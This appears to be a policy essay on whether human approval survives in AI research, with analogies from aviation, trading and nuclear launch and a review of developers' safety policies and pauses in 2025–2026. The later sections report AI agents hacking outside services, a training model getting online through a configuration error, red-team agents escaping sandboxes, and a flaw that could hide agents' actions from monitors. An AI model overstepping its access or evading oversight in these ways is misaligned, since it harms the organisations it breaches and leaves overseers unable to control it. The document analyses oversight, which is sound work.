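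When automated limits are missing or badly set, the damage happens quickly. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second, while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million, and the SEC later fined it $12 million under the new rule.

The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls, which makes one person answerable for them. FindKnowDo's *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* reports the first case in which the SEC charged a chief executive with violating this duty. The SEC complained, among other things, that the executive had not made reasonable inquiries about the firm's annual review of its controls or about the results. A regulator can therefore punish an executive for certifying controls without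 proper checks. But the case also involved other breaches of securities rules, and a regulator might never notice an empty certificate at a firm with no other problems.

People had kept approving individual orders more because of habit and slower technology than because of any statute. The end of that practice is therefore weak evidence of how well a firm rule lasts under competition. It is better evidence of how a regulator may respond once people can't keep up, by letting machines decide individual cases and holding a person responsible for the limits on those decisions.

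### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

A machine could send a launch order without advanced AI, but judging whether a warning of an attack is real is harder. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Keeping a person in this decision takes minutes, and a leader may have very few.

No nuclear-armed state has announced that it will let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control from seven of them: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The American policy has survived a change of government. The Biden administration stated it in October 2022, Congress endorsed a version of it in the defence act for 2025, and the Trump administration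 reaffirmed it in May 2026.

Nobody can easily tell whether a state keeps such a promise. The states have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not discussing how to enforce the principle. Russia opposes using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't clearly define it.

AI may also take over much of the judgement while a person still makes the decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* expects the United States to use AI first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. It lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the dangers. A president with a few minutes to act on an AI's assessment would be in much the same position as a head of research with an AI's summary of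 the safety evidence.

In June 2026, a US Senate committee approved a stricter rule that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but would still allow its use in choosing targets. Xiaodon Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, considers it uncertain whether Congress will pass the rule. Also in June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons.

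States have most likely kept people in charge of nuclear launches out of self-interest, since an accidental nuclear war would destroy the state that started it. In Conitzer's game, the expected damage from removing the person would exceed the benefit, so even a selfish player would leave her in place.

### Rivalry, regulators and visible failures

The table compares the cases by three features that might explain whether a person stayed.

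| Human step | What happened | Do rivals gain by dropping it? | Does one regulator cover the rivals? | Do people see failures and blame someone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third crew member on US airliners | Fell, by 1981 at United | Yes, a salary per flight | Yes | Yes |
| Second pilot on European airliners | Has held | Yes, a salary per flight | Yes | Yes |
| Second pilot on some Citation jets | Fell by exemption, returned after 40 years | Yes, a salary per flight | Yes | Crashes yes, false records only after a review |
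| Second reader of mammograms | Shrinking | Little | No, each country decides | Late, and mostly in statistics |
| Driver on metro trains | Going on new lines, staying on most old ones | Little | No | Yes |
| Human handling of single stock orders | Fell, automated limits took its place | Yes, speed | Yes, within the US | Yes, sometimes within minutes |
| Human decision on nuclear launch | Has held, as far as anyone can tell | Perhaps, a faster response | No | Yes, but possibly too late to matter |

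These cases were chosen from fields with well-documented disputes rather than sampled. Jobs that disappeared without a dispute leave fewer reports, so the table probably makes human steps look more durable than they are. Seven cases also can't establish what causes a rule to last, though they can count against an explanation that fits them badly.

A common regulator explains better than competition does whether a field keeps its human operators. Airlines compete hard on price and all keep two pilots, while metro operators in different cities barely compete and are building lines without drivers. Europe's regulator does not let any airline fly with one pilot, so no airline loses customers to another by waiting for better evidence.

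A regulator doesn't always keep the human in the role, though. American airlines had a regulator too, and they lost their third crew member after an official inquiry found that two were enough. A common regulator mainly stops the most impatient company from deciding for everyone. Whether the role survives then depends on the evidence and on who has to produce it. EASA requires supporters of smaller crews to prove that such crews are safe. An AI developer whose approvals rest only on its own policy can drop them unless somebody persuades it not to.

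Much of the evidence comes from visible failures. The 1981 inquiry could examine a public safety record, and the FAA could compare 18 years of accidents. Where failures are harder to see, as with missed cancers, researchers need large trials to find out what the person contributes. Blame matters because it gives someone inside the company grounds to resist a change that saves money.

Whether the person adds expense or delay is not in the table, but it may matter more for AI research than any of these three differences. A second pilot's salary stays about the same as autopilots improve, whereas an approval with a fixed delay takes up a larger share of a research project as AI gets faster. The closest case is stock trading, where computers became thousands of times faster than people and human approval of ordinary orders disappeared. Launch decisions also have to be made quickly and still require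 a human, but they come up very rarely and a mistake would be far worse.

### How far the cases carry over to AI research

Most of the differences between AI research and these fields make approvals look more fragile in AI research. The work is internal and secret, so a company can remove an approver without any customer noticing, whereas passengers would soon learn that an airline had removed a pilot. Even in aviation, with its licences and logbooks, false training records went undetected for some time.

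AI research also moves much faster than aviation regulation. EASA reached its conclusion in 2025, about eight years after the manufacturers' request in 2017. A developer whose projects take 7.8 days would finish about 375 of them in that time. A regulator that needs years to study each proposed change would either delay AI research much longer than the approvals themselves do or answer too late to matter.

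No single regulator covers all the frontier developers. A new federal law could put American developers under one regulator, as airlines are, but developers in China would still be outside it. This makes the international case closer to nuclear weapons than to aviation. As far as anyone knows, states have kept their promises about launch decisions, but states can see how a mistake would destroy them, while AI developers disagree about how dangerous it is to drop an approval.

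Because there are only a handful of developers, one agency could supervise them far more closely than the FAA can supervise the pilots of 1,250 jets. But each developer makes too few large training runs to collect the kind of evidence that justified changes in other fields. Suppose a company copied the mammography trials by having an AI reviewer judge every large run alongside the head of research, whose decision would still count. To be 95% confident that the AI is wrong less than once in 200 runs, the company would need about 600 judgements without a mistake. At four runs a year, that would take 150 years. Five companies that pooled their results would need 30 years, and somebody would also have to know which judgements were correct.

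Smaller decisions don't have this problem. A developer makes thousands of code changes and small experiments a month, and usually learns soon whether an ordinary one went wrong. It could test an AI reviewer on them properly, as the Swedish trial tested AI on mammograms, and then have people review only the cases the AI flags as doubtful. Human approval of these decisions will probably end, as it did with the second reader and the stockbroker, and a careful company could have good reasons to end it. For large training runs and releases, comparable evidence is unlikely to arrive in time, so a person would still have to approve them if the burden of proof were the same as in European aviation.

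## What AI developers' own approvals require, and how they fared in 2025 and 2026

Each AI developer has written its own policy on which steps need approval and from whom, and can rewrite it, whereas a regulator decides for all European airlines when one pilot is enough. Since the spring of 2025, AI developers have weakened some of their rules, added others and stopped parts of their own research several times.

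### Who has to approve what

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company regularly writes a Risk Report on how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who can appoint directors, but normally don't need permission from either.

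A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are about as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Requiring extra approvers here is sensible, since a company in a race will find the argument very convenient.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not once per model or training run. In between, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions about development and deployment, a term the policy doesn't define. If Anthropic finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff may use the model in the meantime. In the earlier example, where AI works 100 times faster and a project takes 7.8 days, they could finish almost four projects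 in those 30 days, and between 12 and 23 from one Risk Report to the next.

Outside experts also get involved late. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a report covers models that cross its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can ask for a review in other cases. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, by which time the chief executive will normally have approved it. They can publish their criticism but can't block any decision.

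OpenAI links its approvals to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. OpenAI's separate governance framework, written with the law in mind, covers released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for the risk that they get around oversight.

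In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This adapts an older tool, the safety case, to decisions about training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment. A company deciding about deployment can test the finished system, but during training that system doesn't exist yet, so the evidence has to come from smaller runs and earlier versions. Of all the published rules, OpenAI's comes closest to the approval that the head of research gives in the opening case.

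Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses safety cases. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. A revision in September 2025 extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

| | Before or during training | Before internal use | Before release |
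|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions | The same officer approves, and a public analysis may come later | The same officer approves, with a public analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
| OpenAI | Safety documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs, safeguards for Critical models | Strictest security and monitoring for its Astra models | Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
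| Google DeepMind | Tests, but no separate approval of a run | Safety case for large-scale use of models that greatly speed up AI research | A governance body must accept the safety case |

The requirements in the release column are the oldest and clearest. Developers wrote their first policies mainly with outside users in mind, although METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies it compared also set conditions for halting development. The requirements in the training column are the newest and vaguest, and they matter most for the speed of research because a company that delays a release can keep using the model to build the next one.

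Each company's leadership can change its own policy. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, which could include removing an approval, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give advance notice. OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change.

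### How far people have stepped back

These policies cover a few large decisions. In daily research, people have already given up much more control. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

The figure uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "Leads", a person still supervises, and at level 5 no person is needed. In August 2026, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. Level 4 accounted for 26%, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work was at level 5.

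According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

An AI system therefore graded its own contribution, and nobody outside the company has published a check. The method could also easily miss approvals, because a conversation in which two managers agree to start a large run may leave little trace in Slack. The figure is a share of tasks, so it can't be used as 1 − h in Amdahl's formula.

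The zero at level 5 is hard to interpret for now, because Claude still makes mistakes that people have to catch, but it will become more useful than the 26%. If the share at level 4 climbs to 90% while level 5 stays at zero, it will look as if people remained in the work because the company wanted them there. If work instead moves on from level 4 to level 5 within a few months, supervision at level 4 was probably filling a capability gap.

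Anthropic has already replaced human approval of individual actions with automated checks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions.

A second system reviews agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review and passes the 50 or so with the highest priority to people. If each took two hours to read, three full-time reviewers could read them all. This process needs few reviewers and causes almost no delay, but it depends heavily on the ranking, since an important transcript ranked too low won't be read by a person that week.

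Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes where this leads in his "Steps of AI Adoption", in which people end up handling only the exceptions. Work then goes ahead unless someone objects, instead of waiting for approval. In the opening case, the run that is ready at two in the morning waits because the head of research hasn't approved it. If she handled only exceptions, it would start while she slept, unless a system classed it as unusual and woke her. Whoever defines an exception would then have more power over the research than she does.

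OpenAI measures its progress by the length of the tasks its systems can do. In *Research acceleration*, it announced in September 2026 that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. In principle, a person is needed only to hand out the task and judge the result, but in practice people often step in along the way.

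OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People choose the research questions at least partly because AI can't yet do it well enough, so the AI would probably take over that choice by then. It would take over the decision to scale up only if OpenAI wanted it to.

### A record of changes and stops

The table lists the main changes to approvals, and to the standards approvers apply, since spring 2025. It includes pauses because deciding when to resume is an approval.

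| Date | What the company did | Effect | Trigger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Weakened | Competition | None |
| May 2025 | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard must stop | Weakened | Its own analysis of threats | None |
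| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Weakened | Concern that rivals would carry on | None |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Added | Policy revision | None known |
| July 2026 | OpenAI stopped tool use by frontier models in its research clusters and cleared workloads one by one | Added | Attack on Hugging Face | Different for each workload |
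| August 2026 | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Kept | The attack, and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks |
| August 2026 | OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run | Kept | The same | Until 28 August |
| August 2026 | Anthropic reported a pause of its higher-risk training environments | Kept | Followed breaches by its own models | Several weeks |
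| September 2026 | OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue | Added | Followed the summer's incidents | Unknown |
| September 2026 | OpenAI paused training and tool use of its most capable models | Kept | An agent in training got online | 11 days |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Kept | Internal tests | No new date announced |
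| October 2026 | Anthropic admitted embedded evaluators from METR | Added | Its own commitment in September | None known |
| November 2026 | Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a new model | Kept | Risk that someone would steal the weights | More than a month |
| November 2026 | Anthropic had adopted a wait before new models may do capabilities research | Added | Amodei's pacing proposal | 14 days per model |

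"Kept" here means people held back work that was ready or under way because they weren't satisfied it was safe. It doesn't mean the head of research refused a written request. The companies rarely disclose who made the decision.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this commitment with plans that the company expects to carry out regardless of what others do, and with more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in the new safety roadmap aren't hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

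Anthropic says it dropped the pledge because, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. People who expect competition to remove approvals would predict this reason. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen, so it dropped the pledge before it had to choose between honoring it and keeping up with other developers.

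The remaining promises are conditional. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a model that can automate its research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It says it will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's own protections are worse than theirs. It doesn't promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

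The earlier game between two developers provides a good argument for making the promise conditional. A company that keeps its approvals only if its rival does the same gives the rival a reason to keep them, provided that each can see what the other does, whereas keeping them unconditionally gives the rival no reason. However, Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all of its competitors, which it will hardly ever have while approvals stay secret. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

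People disagree about whether the old pledge was ever firm. Karnofsky (2026) led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says he thinks it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and he holds the company responsible for that. A reader of the post objected that, in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. The pledge mattered to those employees when they chose where to work, if they believed this, and the next pledge will probably matter less.

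Anthropic has also redefined the danger it watches for. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Under the current version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost. It also crosses if AI is the likely reason that progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models.

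In July, Anthropic specified that the threshold isn't crossed if AI merely makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, and AI restores the old rate, then AI has doubled the speed of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is likely to continue rather than accelerate, which is fair if the aim is to detect an explosion. But METR's estimate that AI nearly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve is right at the threshold under one reading of "twice as fast", and may be well below it under the July reading. External review and the conditional promises to delay both depend on whether a model crosses the threshold.

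### The stops of 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they also hacked four other services that OpenAI hasn't named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running anywhere they could execute code or use tools with internet access, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. It soon restored a limited, more secure way of running code. Staff then examined each workload separately to decide whether it could safely resume.

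Many workloads involving Astra, the model with possible Critical cyber capabilities, were still on hold on 18 August. Safety and alignment research had priority in moving to the new, more secure environments. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run restarted on 28 August.

An approval before the attack would probably not have prevented it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admits in *The Defender's Window* that the incident showed the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks. Even an approver who read all the evidence would therefore have seen an underestimate of the models' abilities. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on what it considered most dangerous, the internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, and didn't monitor every evaluation in which models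 used tools. It now monitors all such evaluations for models at or above the level of its earlier model Sol.

The attack also showed how old OpenAI's rules were. Most of its Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is rewriting the framework because its models are reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when the company drafted it.

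At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

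OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reach an outside chatbot. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The public learned of this three weeks later, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

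OpenAI's decision to resume training is a rare case where both an approval of this size and the evidence behind it are visible. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected those environments to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and decided to train its most capable models without internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate.

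All this took just eleven days, which was possible only because AI did much of the searching. The people who approved the restart relied on AI systems to find security holes that could let AI systems escape. OpenAI reports that its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. That is reassuring if the agents tried as hard as they could, but an approver has no easy way to know whether they did.

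Outside checks came later. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

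The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI caught the problem before customers had the model.

### Do developers accept delay, or only react to accidents?

People who expect approvals to last can find a lot of support in this record. OpenAI's two pauses between July and the start of October totaled 25 days, about as long as twelve two-day approvals. Anthropic delayed a training run for more than a month. Both companies were competing hard at the time, and no law made them stop. A developer that can tolerate delays this long can also tolerate waiting two days for its head of research to give an approval.

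The stops even give developers a selfish reason to check more carefully. Under the earlier condition p·c·L > d, an approval is worth having if the disasters it prevents would delay work by more days than the approval does. Suppose that the disaster is only a two-week pause and that the approver catches half of the runs that would cause one. A two-day approval saves time overall if more than 29% of runs would otherwise end in such a pause, which is unlikely. For a six-hour approval, the threshold is just under 4%. OpenAI had two stops of roughly this length in about two months, so quick approvals may already save more time than they take, without counting any harm to outsiders. This assumes that the approver would have caught something, which she probably wouldn't have in July.

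The order of events supports the opposite reading. OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents had broken into other companies, and tightened them again after another agent had got online. Anthropic paused its riskier environments after its models had breached three organisations. In each case, the work had gone ahead under whatever approvals existed. The one rule that could have forced a company to stop for as long as safety required was removed in February, before anyone had to obey it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports Anthropic's view that if one developer pauses alone, this only changes who leads.

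The company could end each pause when it chose. OpenAI itself decided what counted as a sufficient repair in September and was training again 11 days later. Anthropic's old pledge set no limit on how long a pause could last. If adequate safeguards had taken two years to invent, Anthropic would have had to wait two years or break the pledge. Accepting short pauses while refusing an open-ended one is consistent, but a company willing to make only modest sacrifices for safety would do the same.

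The August and September pauses fit both readings because they show a willingness to lose weeks but also followed accidents. The August pause is the more mixed case because OpenAI also attributes it to the preliminary evidence about Astra. Finding such evidence and tightening controls before the model does harm is how the Preparedness Framework is supposed to work. Outsiders can't tell how long OpenAI would have paused for that reason alone.

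The February change and OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals fit only the view that competition gradually weakens approvals, since both companies cite what other developers might do. By contrast, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks most like an approval that worked in advance, though it protected the public more than it slowed research. It also came a week after an accident, when OpenAI had strong reason to be careful. The 14-day wait is too new to be strong evidence, and Anthropic hasn't yet had to observe it while a rival was about to overtake it.

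Competition was also weaker that summer than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the same weeks, so neither was falling behind a rival working at full speed. Each also knew that journalists and officials were watching, which makes it easier to pause and harder to carry on. A company faces no such pressure when it makes a decision about a training run that nobody outside has heard of.

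Anthropic delayed training, rather than a release, for more than a month to protect its model weights. This is the hardest case to explain as a reaction to an accident, since the company has reported no theft that prompted it. But outsiders have only the company's own account of the delay.
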